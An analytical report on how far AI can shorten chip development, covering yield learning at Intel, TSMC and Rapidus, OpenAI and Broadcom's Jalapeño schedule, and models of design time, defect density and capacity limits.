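Intel moves a process from development to volume production under a policy called "copy exactly". Since about 1991, it has started volume production with the same equipment and recipe that it used in development, and has allowed changes only once yields are high. Terwiesch and Xu compare two of Intel's ramps. On the 1.0-micrometre process, the last before the policy, yield dropped when the process moved to volume production. On the 0.5-micrometre process, yield continued along the development factory's curve. The comparison covers only two processes, years apart, and the Intel Foundation partly funded the work. Suppliers complained that the policy left Intel with outdated machines.

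In Terwiesch and Xu's mathematical model, a factory's knowledge grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks with every change to the recipe. Freezing the recipe for a while can be the best policy even if changing it would cost nothing, especially when engineers understand the process poorly at first and the product will sell for only a short time. So AI that constantly generates recipe improvements could slow a factory down if each one makes some of the engineers' earlier work obsolete.

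Experiments also take machine time away from chips that the company could sell. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, analyse this trade-off with a mathematical model rather than factory data. High prices early in a product's life make each experiment expensive, but early discoveries are worth more because they improve every later wafer. Under some conditions, the best policy is to run only experiments at first and then switch entirely to production. Bohn and Lapré describe a more gradual change in real factories, which start with only experiments, then limit them to a quota of perhaps 5%, and stop them near the end of the process's life. AI that got more information from each experimental wafer would leave more capacity for making chips to sell.

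### TSMC's N2

In 2025 TSMC published a comparison of defect density ($D_0$) across its recent nodes. Two quarters before mass production, N2 had a lower $D_0$ than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. This is a good result because N2 is TSMC's first node with transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

TSMC said that high production volume and a wide variety of products made defects fall faster, and that N2 had more new tape-outs than earlier nodes. This is compatible with Hatch and Mowery's finding. More wafers provide more data and more room for experiments, and different layouts expose different weaknesses, but engineers still have to find and remove the causes.

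The N2 comparison is relative, so it doesn't give the yield of a particular chip. For a sense of scale, AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* reports that the older N7 process had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production began. At that density, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 49% for an 8-square-centimetre chip and 91% for a 1-square-centimetre chip.

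At its 2026 symposium, TSMC said that N2 was still on a better yield learning curve than N3. Several things besides AI could explain the difference. TSMC planned to have N2 in production at five factory phases within the first year, and each one adds data about defects. It has also brought its research and factory teams closer together, which it says made technology transfer 20% faster than for N3. It coordinates its large sites through one manufacturing system with standard recipes and machine settings, so a yield fix found in one factory can spread quickly to the rest. Tom's Hardware compares this system to Intel's "copy exactly".

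TSMC gave one figure for AI, a cut of more than 20% in the time it takes to validate new machines and bring them into high-volume production. The AI did this by comparing and fine-tuning the machines' settings. This helps a new factory start sooner, but the figure doesn't measure how fast engineers remove defects. Faster learning on each new node isn't a sign of AI either, because N5 was already ahead of N7 at the same stage when it entered production in 2020, well before today's language models.

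### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel's yield figures for its 18A node are harder to interpret. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the yield at 70% (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). He did not say whether this meant chips that function, chips that also meet their speed and power targets, or chips that Intel can sell (凤凰网, 2026, *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%*).

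Higher yield figures had already circulated. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) passed on a market rumour of 85% in July. In September, 吕's *英特尔或克服制造难题 18A工艺良品率已达80%* (2026) described a report of about 80% for Panther Lake in the second quarter. The figures may refer to different products or different kinds of yield, or the unofficial ones may be wrong. For a 1-square-centimetre chip, a 70% yield implies a $D_0$ of 0.36 and an 85% yield implies 0.16. If each cycle cut $D_0$ by 25%, going from 70% to 85% would take 2.7 cycles, or nearly 11 months at 120 days each.

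吕 reports that John Pitzer, an Intel vice president, said in late 2025 that 18A's yield was rising by 7% a month, in line with a healthy ramp. If Pitzer meant 7% of the current yield, a 1-square-centimetre chip that started at 50% would reach about 66% after four months. Its $D_0$ would fall from 0.69 to 0.42, a cut of 39%, so the 40% in the learning model is at least realistic. If he meant percentage points, the improvement was faster still, but it could not have lasted long.

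Two of the known changes at Intel fit the older research well. In June its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, admitted that Intel had tried to take too big a step with 18A. *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Intel now stabilises the chips' performance first and then raises yield month by month. Much the same order works best in Terwiesch and Xu's model. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had fixed the variation in yield between wafers. If the report is right, Intel's experiments should have become easier to interpret, as Bohn's work predicts. AI may have helped with either change, but Intel could have made both without it.

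Intel may be learning faster on its next node, 14A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Zinsner as saying in August that Intel had not seen defects fall this quickly since its 22-nanometre process. The article cautions that Intel may count defects differently now than it did 16 years ago, that the two processes may not have had the same defect density at this stage, and that 14A is about two years from mass production. Intel developed the 22-nanometre process around 2010, so by its own account it could learn this fast before modern AI existed.

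### Rapidus and shorter cycles

Rapidus plans to shorten the learning cycle by processing wafers one at a time at every step. It aims to make a 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and in 15 days for priority batches ("hot lots").

In an ordinary factory, some machines process many wafers at once, while others, such as lithography machines, process them one at a time. Wafers in a batch spend much of their time waiting for one another. If a machine needs two minutes per wafer and all 25 wafers must finish before the batch moves on, each wafer spends 50 minutes there, including 48 minutes of waiting. Over 1,000 such steps, the waiting adds up to about 33 days. Tom's Hardware notes that processing wafers singly at every step would use the machines less efficiently, and that TSMC does not seem to be planning to do so.

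If each cycle cut $D_0$ by 25%, 50-day cycles would bring it from 0.4 to 0.1 in 240 days. This would fall to 72 days if every experiment were a 15-day hot lot and the analysis took no time, though few factories could give that many wafers priority. This is still a plan. By September 2025 Rapidus had taped out its first 2-nanometre test chip, and van Gerven reports that it intended to begin mass production in 2027.

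Rapidus may also learn less from each cycle than an established foundry, because it has less experience and will probably have fewer wafers and customers at first. If each 50-day cycle cut $D_0$ by only 11%, Rapidus would lower it no faster than a factory that cut it by 25% every 120 days.

TSMC has shortened cycle times by simplifying the process. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* explains that the N6 node does this by using more layers of extreme-ultraviolet lithography than N7. Like single-wafer processing, this changes the machines and the sequence of steps, and it doesn't depend on AI. Rapidus aims to cut cycle time by 58%, whereas the best AI dispatching in Stöckermann and colleagues' simulation of a real factory reduced lateness, a related measure, by up to 4%.

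## One chip's schedule with both kinds of gain applied

The published dates for Jalapeño, the chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models, are enough to test both kinds of gain on a real schedule. TSMC makes the chip on N3P, a version of its established 3-nanometre process, so it had already done most of the learning that a new process requires. On these dates, halving the design time would bring the first chips forward more than cutting the time for everything after tape-out by 20%. For the bulk of the chips, which change saves more time depends on which date is used for the start of design.

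### From first hiring to volume

Jalapeño is an ASIC for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that the main die is about 840 square millimetres, near the largest area a single exposure can print. The package also holds a smaller die for input and output and six stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

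In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance ASIC on an advanced process. The announcement's summary line wrongly gives nine months as the time "from design to production". OpenAI had only engineering samples in June and was still qualifying the chip for production in August.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both counts can be right, because OpenAI's nine months would start in February 2025 and leave out roughly the first seven. Those seven months probably included early architecture work as well as hiring, since Shan and colleagues say design work began in mid-2024.

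| Date | Event | Months after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and first design work | −16 |
| February 2025 | Implied start of OpenAI's nine months | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | 6 |
| August 2026 | Results from A0 chips, with B0 in the factory | 9 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | 13 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the output due | 25 |

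The May date is an inference from Shan and colleagues' report that bring-up had lasted three months by late August. They also describe the August results as coming "9 months into the program", but they count from tape-out, so this is a different period from OpenAI's nine months. Their November date is for the design of the whole CoWoS package, so the layout of the main die may have gone to TSMC a little earlier.

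The latest public update is Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September. Chief executive Hock Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the previous quarter and was on track for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. (AI companies often measure chip orders by the power the equipment will draw.) The chips shipped were probably samples. Tan spoke of "production shipments" for a new Google chip but not for Jalapeño, and a week earlier Shan and colleagues had written that OpenAI would have nothing beyond engineering samples for some time. As of early December, neither Broadcom nor OpenAI appears to have announced that deployment has begun.

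The planned dates have hardly moved. Morningstar's *Broadcom* puts the two companies' public agreement in autumn 2025, and iAfrica reported then that the first racks would go into use in late 2026. In June 2026 Tan still expected production in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The project seems to be on time, but the fast design did not bring the public date forward. The design was nearly finished when the companies set that date, and they presumably already knew how quickly it was going.

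### What AI contributed to the design

Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to design an ASIC from scratch at 18 to 24 months. Jalapeño was 2 to 2.7 times faster by OpenAI's count, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times faster by the 16-month count. Tom's Hardware doesn't say when the usual period begins, so it is hard to know which comparison is fairer.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI models explored possible implementations, shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification, and improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. OpenAI does not say how many weeks any of this saved.

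In the design work, figures are given only for the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI made the matrix engines, which multiply large tables of numbers, 10% smaller and the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, 8% smaller. OpenAI said these circuits also improved in speed and power, but did not give the operating conditions for the comparison.

These gains improve the product more than the schedule. Suppose the matrix engines originally filled 30% of the die and the SIMD units 10%. Shrinking them would free 3.8% of the die, or about 32 square millimetres. OpenAI says it used the improvement to fit more computing into the chip "on schedule". That could have saved time if engineers would otherwise have spent weeks shrinking the circuits by hand, but without the improvement the team might have accepted a slightly slower chip on the same date.

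AI also helped write software for the chips after they came back. Each AI model needs kernels, small programs that carry out its main calculations on a particular chip. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, helped the team get three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) running at high performance within two months, although none of them had been in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. AI can therefore shorten the period after tape-out without changing anything in the factory.

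Several other things could explain a fast design. OpenAI credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which lets it deliver new designs faster than other companies. A new team working alone would be slow to develop and verify the parts Tan lists as Broadcom's strengths, such as high-speed links and memory connections.

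Tan also claimed that Broadcom was already shipping its version of Google's latest TPU ahead of MediaTek's, even though work on MediaTek's had started earlier. The two chips differ, and Tan was promoting Broadcom, but if the claim is right, the choice of partner can affect a schedule considerably.

The design may have been easier than its size suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory. Engineers can design and check one slice and then copy it, although they still have to verify the connections between slices. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily, had a strong team, made pragmatic choices and did not have to support older software.

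They nevertheless see the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design. The schedule is good evidence that AI is useful in a real project, but weak evidence of how much time AI saves. If the normal time is 18 months and AI accounts for half of the reduction, AI would have saved 4.5 months on OpenAI's count but only one month on the 16-month count.

### Halving design or cutting the later time by a fifth

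Let $D$ be the design time and $M$ the time from tape-out to delivery. If AI cuts the first by a fraction $a$ and the second by a fraction $b$, and everything after tape-out can start as soon as the design is ready, the total saving is

$$S = aD + bM$$

Here $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2. Both are illustrative. The table gives the saving in months for each way of counting.

| Design time | Delivery means | Halving design saves | Cutting later time by 20% saves | Both save |
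|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | First deployment, month 13 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 9 months | Most of the output, month 25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 16 months | First deployment, month 13 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 16 months | Most of the output, month 25 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |

Faster design saves more time in three of the four rows. In the fourth, where the count starts late (February 2025) and ends late (December 2027), it saves only half a month less.

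On the nine-month count, the calendar would change as follows.

| Change | Tape-out | First deployment | Most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of November 2025 | End of December 2026 | End of December 2027 |
| Design takes half the time | Mid-July 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | Mid-August 2027 |
| Later time falls by 20% | End of November 2025 | Mid-October 2026 | End of July 2027 |
| Both | Mid-July 2025 | Late May 2026 | Mid-March 2027 |

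Halving design time and cutting the later stages by 20% each save 4.5 months when a chip is delivered 22.5 months after tape-out, which for Jalapeño is mid-October 2027. The 20% cut saves more only on chips due after that. If output grew steadily from nothing in January 2027 to its peak in December, the average chip would arrive around the end of August, 21 months after tape-out. The 20% cut would bring that chip forward by 4.2 months, slightly less than halving design time would. If design is counted as taking 16 months, the savings are not equal until 40 months after tape-out, in March 2029.

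The choice of 20% matters just as much, and it favors manufacturing. In the central scenario of Wang's hypothetical project, the work before tape-out shrinks by about 42%, including the added overhead, and the work after it by 7.5%. The same cuts would save Jalapeño 3.8 or 6.8 months of design, depending on how design time is counted, but only 1.0 month after tape-out for the first chips and 1.9 months for the bulk. Faster design would then save more in all four cases.

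The gains from AI in factories look smaller still. In the earlier examples, faster mask calculation saved up to seven days, and skipping half of the measurement stops saved about three. Together they save up to about ten days, or 2.5% of the 13 months to first deployment. If both the A0 and the B0 wafers were on the critical path, the saving would double to 20 days, or 5%.

Halving the design time could be difficult too, because AI already helped bring it down to nine months. Further savings would have to come from the remaining work, including decisions that people still make. But the team designed the chip in 2025, with AI models much weaker than those of late 2026, so there may well be more time to save.

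An earlier tape-out brings delivery forward only if the other parts are ready. Jalapeño was among the first chips to use HBM4, after Nvidia's and AMD's, according to Shan and colleagues. With a tape-out in July 2025, OpenAI would have needed that memory 4.5 months sooner, when supplies may have been tighter. It would also have needed data centres and a place in TSMC's production plans sooner. A company that expects a short design time from the start can arrange these things earlier, but one that finishes unexpectedly early may have to wait.

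OpenAI could also use faster design to release chips more often. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reported that the second generation was being prepared for tape-out. If that tape-out happens around the end of 2026, it will come about 13 months after the first, and the second design will be finished just as the first chip goes into use. Each generation could still take a year or more to get from tape-out to customers.

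### The 25 months after tape-out

The first six months are consistent with normal production time, assuming about two weeks for the first masks, four months for fabrication and six weeks for packaging. TSMC had to process these wafers whether or not it had more to learn about N3P.

Bring-up began in about May, and by late June the samples were running AI models at the intended clock speed and power. This first version, A0, worked unusually well, but OpenAI still made a second, B0. Shan and colleagues report that B0 gives about 25% more performance per watt and makes it easier to trace what the chip is doing. They describe B0 as an improvement rather than a repair, so better verification might not have removed the need for it, though a more accurate estimate of power use before tape-out might have.

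B0 was already in the factory in August. If its wafers started in July, four months of fabrication and six weeks of packaging would end in mid-December, leaving almost no time before the planned deployment. The first chips in use may therefore be A0 parts, with B0 following in 2027.

Qualification and preparation for data centres overlap with this second pass. OpenAI said in August that it was continuing production qualification, maturing the software and preparing to operate the chips at scale. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI will collect reliability data with data-centre partners until January. AI can write some of the software and analyse the test results, but it can't shorten the time the tests take to run.

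The remaining 12 months are the ramp to volume, which was always due in 2027. In March, Tan already expected OpenAI to deploy over a gigawatt of the chips in 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and by June the companies had a contract for 1.3 gigawatts.

A rough calculation suggests that wafer processing is not why the ramp takes a year. Shan and colleagues say that a pair of racks with 128 Jalapeño chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. OpenAI therefore needs about 1.04 million chips if the 1.3 gigawatts cover only the racks, and fewer if they also cover cooling and other equipment.

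A wafer has room for about 61 dies of 840 square millimetres. Under the Poisson model, with an assumed defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, 43% of dies would have no defects. Jalapeño tolerates some faulty cores and memory channels. If every die could survive one defect, the yield would be 79%, and the whole order would need about 21,000 wafers. TSMC's N2 lines were still new at the end of 2025 but could already make 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month.

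In the same model, further process learning would help little. Cutting the defect density by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.08, would raise the yield to 85% and reduce the number of wafers needed by 7%. That would save about 25 days if wafers limited output throughout the 12-month ramp, but it wouldn't bring the final date forward if something else limited output. TSMC will probably still find a few layout patterns in Jalapeño that fail more often than they should, but fixing those is a small job compared with learning a new process.

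Memory, packaging materials and buildings are more likely to be the limits. A million chips with six stacks of HBM4 each need more than six million stacks. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports Tan's warning that either the memory shortage or delays in building data centres can postpone the use of Broadcom's chips. Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly more", but he was unsure whether customers could install the chips in time. Substrates, the small boards inside chip packages, are also scarce, and Broadcom expects a plant in Singapore to help in its 2027 financial year.

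So the 20% cut in the later time would have to come mostly from sources other than process learning. OpenAI could, for example, skip a stepping, pay for hot lots or secure memory sooner. An AI tool that reduced defects on N3P would affect one of the smallest parts of Jalapeño's schedule.

### Comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin is a useful comparison because each of its compute dies is about the same size as Jalapeño's, TSMC makes the dies on the same process, and both products use HBM4. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin's package design taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's, and that Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026.

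| Chip | Tape-out | First use or shipment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | October 2025 | August 2026, systems starting to ship | 10 months |
| Jalapeño | November 2025 | End of 2026, planned deployment | 13 months |

If Jalapeño had also taken ten months, OpenAI could have begun deployment at the end of September. That would have cut the time after tape-out by 23%, so the illustrative 20% is achievable for an experienced company. But AI in the factory can't explain the difference, because TSMC makes both chips on the same process. Nvidia has launched many generations of AI chips and buys memory and packaging in very large quantities, while OpenAI was launching its first chip, with new racks and new software. The B0 stepping may also have added some time.

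The milestones don't match exactly, though, because Rubin's is the start of shipments to customers and Jalapeño's is the start of use. Broadcom counted Jalapeño as shipped in a quarter that ended on 2 August, about eight months after tape-out. Those shipments probably weren't equivalent to Nvidia's, since OpenAI was still qualifying the chip three weeks after the quarter ended. If they were equivalent, Jalapeño was faster than Rubin.

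Shan and colleagues are more impressed by Jalapeño's schedule than by Rubin's. They compare how quickly each company got good results from its silicon. They find that Jalapeño already produced more output per megawatt than Rubin had in published tests from July. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño figures, and SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab. Shan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's software has progressed faster, partly because AI writes so much of it.

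That may be true, but Rubin reached customers first. Good software three months after the first chips arrive is an advantage because it could let OpenAI use each batch as soon as it is installed. OpenAI still has to wait for the B0 wafers to be finished and for the memory they need.

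## Whether manufacturing learning cancels faster design

TSMC had largely learned to make N3P chips before Jalapeño taped out, so the design did not have to wait for the process. On a newer process it might have to. This leads to an argument that faster design gains no time at all, which has four premises:

1. A chip reaches volume only when its slowest chain of dependent work ends.
2. On a new node, the process reaches a usable yield later than the design could be ready.
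3. Yield learning needs wafers to pass through the factory, so computation shortens it less than it shortens design.
4. Faster design does not speed up yield learning.

The conclusion is that faster design does not bring volume silicon forward.

### What follows from the premises

Suppose a design tapes out in month $t_d$, and a factory that has already mastered the process needs $L$ months to deliver the first commercial chips. If the process reaches a usable yield in month $t_y$, delivery starts in month

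$$V = \max(t_d + L,\; t_y)$$

In the example below, design takes 12 months, $L$ is 8 months, and AI halves the design time.

| Chip | Usable yield | Delivery with 12-month design | Delivery with 6-month design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established node | already reached | month 20 | month 14 | 6 months |
| New node, process nearly ready | month 17 | month 20 | month 17 | 3 months |
| New node, process late | month 24 | month 24 | month 24 | none |

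The conclusion that manufacturing learning cancels faster design is right for a chip whose process is late. It would be right even if AI shortened yield learning as much as design, as long as the process still finished last. The difference between the two speedups matters more for the future, because if AI keeps shortening design faster than yield learning, more designs will be finished before their process is ready.

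But the conclusion covers every chip and the premises describe a late process only on new nodes, so the argument also needs the premise that chips sold in volume are mostly on new nodes.

### Chips on nodes already in production

That further premise is false for much of the market. N3, N5 and N7 brought in 71% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and N2 only 8%, according to 张's transcript of the October earnings call. These figures include phone chips and other products, but Nvidia's Rubin and OpenAI's Jalapeño are both made on N3P.

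Established nodes will also stay important longer than they used to. C. C. Wei said on the call that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. Because of demand for N3, the company is making an exception and plans to start production at new N3 factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028.

A company can choose an older node to get a chip to market sooner. Ning and colleagues modeled the same chip on different processes and report that an older process can "decrease" time to market by 73 to 116% compared with the most advanced ones. Time to market can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the advanced processes take 73 to 116% longer. Part of the difference arises because layout takes more effort on advanced nodes.

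One reply is that an older node may not be good enough. If a rival's N2 chip uses much less power, an N3 chip that arrives six months earlier may still lose most of its customers. Some products, such as AMD's MI455X, also need dies from the newer node.

But new nodes soon become established. If a team starts an N2 design in December 2026 and tapes it out nine months later, the factories will have been making N2 chips in volume for nearly two years. By then the argument will apply mainly to A14, which TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028.

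### How good a yield has to be

How soon yield becomes usable also depends on the chip's value, because a valuable chip can be worth selling at a very low yield. In the earlier example, a wafer held about three good dies of 8 square centimetres at a defect density of 0.4, and about 29 at 0.1. If the wafer costs $20,000, each good die costs roughly $7,000 at the higher density and $700 at the lower. A company that can sell its processors for $30,000 might accept the higher cost, though it would need almost ten times as many wafers to make the same number of chips.

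Spare cores also let a chip reach usable yield sooner. The table shows how long each chip takes to reach a 50% yield if defect density starts at 0.4 and, as in the earlier learning model, each 120-day cycle removes a quarter of the defects.

| Chip | Defect density needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 square centimetres, no spares | 0.09 | 640 days |
| 8 square centimetres, survives one defect in 80% of its area | 0.18 | 325 days |
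| 8 square centimetres, survives one defect anywhere | 0.21 | 270 days |
| 1 square centimetre, no spares | 0.69 | none |

With spare circuits covering 80% of its area, the large die reaches 50% yield about ten months sooner, even though the factory learns no faster. Few of the design speedups reported so far would save that much time.

*ZettaLith* (2025), which proposes a very large AI processor, takes this idea further. The processor would consist of many copies of the same structure and would need only about 40% of the die area on a wafer to work. *ZettaLith* estimates that such designs could enter high-volume production 12 to 18 months before conventional ones, partly because a repetitive layout also simplifies the mask calculation. It suggests using TSMC's A14 process for production in 2027, a year before TSMC plans to start volume production.

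Under the learning model, a gain of about a year looks plausible, but ZettaLith exists only on paper. TSMC plans only risk production of its A14 process in 2027, so even a chip that tolerated most defects might not get enough wafers for volume production. Spare circuits also take up chip space that the company could use for something else once yields improve.

A chip designed with spare cores can reach volume production sooner on a new node, but this is not evidence that faster design has the same effect, since a slow team can include spares too. AI helps if it gives engineers time to add and verify repair circuits they would otherwise have left out, or to prepare a second version made from smaller dies.

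### What early designs teach the factory

Faster design can speed up yield learning if it gives the factory something to learn from sooner. A team that finishes a draft layout early can put part of it on a test chip. If the layout contains a pattern that prints badly, the factory then has more time to correct the problem before the final design arrives. TSMC credits the number and variety of N2 products with helping defects fall faster.

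The first products on a node, known as lead products, can help in the same way. A small phone chip can yield well on a process that produces almost no working large AI processors. The phone company can sell its chips and pay for thousands of wafers while the factory uses the results to remove defects that would also have ruined the larger chip. If AI gets the phone chip to the factory earlier, the AI processor could also reach volume production earlier.

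An early test chip may reveal little new, because foundries already run their own test structures before customers' designs arrive. It also needs a sufficiently accurate PDK and space on a busy development line. If it removed one 120-day learning cycle from the critical path of the late process in the first table, usable yield would come in month 20 instead of month 24. If it only revealed a fault that engineers would have fixed in parallel with other work, usable yield would still come in month 24.

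### Getting more from each wafer

AI can also shorten yield learning directly, by helping engineers find more causes of failure in each batch. Data from the chips themselves can help too. In a webinar described by SemiWiki, proteanTecs, which sells chip-monitoring technology, argued that conventional monitors miss problems that affect particular signal paths under real workloads, and that better data would shorten the period between first silicon and volume production. This is plausible, but it is a sales pitch, and engineers who find a weak signal path still have to fix its cause.

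Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC moved its CoWoS packaging from development to high-volume manufacturing 30% faster than in earlier generations, and SoIC, its method of stacking dies vertically, 75% faster. TSMC did not attribute either gain to AI, but the gains suggest that physics alone does not determine how long such transitions take.

Chen (2026) writes in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that test-chip turnaround is starting to move from months towards days. This may describe smaller or simpler hardware that teams use to check part of a design, but it can't describe full wafers on an advanced process, since even Rapidus is aiming for 15 days with its priority batches.

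The claim that computation shortens yield learning less than it shortens design holds up well so far, because no chipmaker has shown that AI cut its yield learning by nearly as much as the reported gains in design.

### Paying for faster manufacturing

Companies can also pay for faster production, but even a priority batch, or "hot lot", takes weeks. Around 2009, SemiAccurate reported that TSMC needed six to eight weeks for a hot lot of Nvidia's GT300 graphics chip, and closer to eight at the time. Today's processes have many more steps.

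In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Negele (2025) looked for other ways to save time. Negele estimates how long each step takes from a new graphics processor's tape-out to its mass production on an existing node, and lists ways to shorten the process. Negele finds that companies could probably go faster if they spent more than is currently economically viable. The question matters to Negele because faster production of new chips could speed up AI development, which could in turn help produce the next chips.

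One way to spend more is to start production wafers before testing the design. A company normally starts wafers in volume only after samples pass their first tests, perhaps six months after tape-out. Suppose it instead starts 5,000 wafers at tape-out, each costing $20,000. It gains six months if the first version of the chip is good enough, and wastes $100 million if it isn't.

| Chance that the first version works | Average time gained | Average waste | Waste per month gained |
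|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.8 months | $86 million | $102 million |
| 61% | 3.7 months | $39 million | $11 million |

The 14% is the survey figure for first-silicon success, and the 61% is the earlier estimate for a team that catches three quarters of the serious bugs it would otherwise have missed. If a month's head start is worth $50 million, the gamble makes sense only with the better verification. AI that improves verification could therefore make faster manufacturing worth paying for, even with no change in the factory. The losses would be smaller if the company could hold some wafers before the wiring layers are added and fix bugs by changing those layers.

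Negele studied existing nodes, so the finding doesn't show that money can fix a process with poor yield. Paying for speed also works better for one company than for all of them, since not every batch can be a hot lot. Throwing away 5,000 wafers is harder to justify when another customer could have used them.

### Capacity as a separate constraint

A process can have excellent yield and still not produce enough chips. If wafers, packaging and memory are available in sufficient quantity only from month $t_c$, the formula becomes

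$$V = \max(t_d + L,\; t_y,\; t_c)$$

In the established-node example, a six-month design would allow delivery in month 14. If the company can't get enough packaging until month 18, it saves two months instead of six, and better yield learning on the process might not help.

TSMC described this kind of shortage throughout 2026. In June, its CEO, C.C. Wei, said that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Lisa Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He expected the shortage to last a long time (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). In October, TSMC said that it had checked its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power supplies and still found more demand than it could meet. The company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

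Among the latest reports, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) gives a similar forecast from China's largest contract chipmaker. On 23 November, DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) also reported that advanced capacity was still short of demand, citing Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association. Hou was speaking at a meeting the premier had called partly to maintain economic confidence.

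These companies benefit when investors and customers believe demand is strong, and several of the statements came as markets were worrying about AI spending. But TSMC is investing in line with its forecast. It is spending $60 to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 and expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. If demand falls short, capacity will become easier to get, and more of the time AI saves in design will lead to earlier deliveries.

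Building more factories can't end a shortage quickly, because a new foundry takes three to four years to construct, according to Ning and colleagues. TSMC says the machines it needs are also scarce. Packaging capacity has been growing faster. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. But in Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Burke calls packaging the industry's chokepoint and suggests that it could limit Jalapeño's deployment more than design ever did.

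If the yield of a large die rises from 45% to 60%, the factory produces a third more working dies from the same number of wafers. This helps only if wafers are what limits production. If memory is in short supply, the extra dies have to wait for it.

A capacity shortage also limits the total number of chips more than it delays a new one. Suppose a company has a fixed 10,000 N3 wafers a month and uses them for an old processor. Its new processor, on the same node, does 50% more work per wafer. If faster design gets the new chip ready four months early, the company can switch its wafers over sooner and gain as much computing as 20,000 more wafers of the old chip would provide, without a new factory. This works only if the new chip's packaging and memory are also available.

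### What faster design buys when the date is fixed

When a team can't deliver earlier, it can start later and base the design on newer information. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting chip design time from 18–24 months to under a year, but that companies still have to predict their needs years in advance. With shorter design time, they don't have to predict as far ahead.

Suppose a chip has a fixed tape-out date and reaches volume production 12 months later. Suppose also that each assumption about how customers will use it has a 3% chance of becoming outdated each month.

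| Design time | Age of the specification at volume | Chance that an assumption still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 30 months | 40% |
| 9 months | 21 months | 53% |
| None | 12 months | 69% |

Although the chip arrives on the same day, halving its design time from 18 to 9 months makes it noticeably more likely to suit its users. Even with instant design, though, its specification would be a year old when it arrived.

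The freeze date matters most for chips built around a single AI model. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* describes a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, made by Taalas, a start-up that AMD has since acquired. The chip uses TSMC's older 6-nanometre process and produces 16,960 tokens a second for each user, 48 times as many as Nvidia's B200. But the model dates from 2024 and was weak even then compared with the best models. Because the process was mature, yield learning was probably not the main reason for the delay between model and chip. A later freeze would have let Taalas use a newer model.

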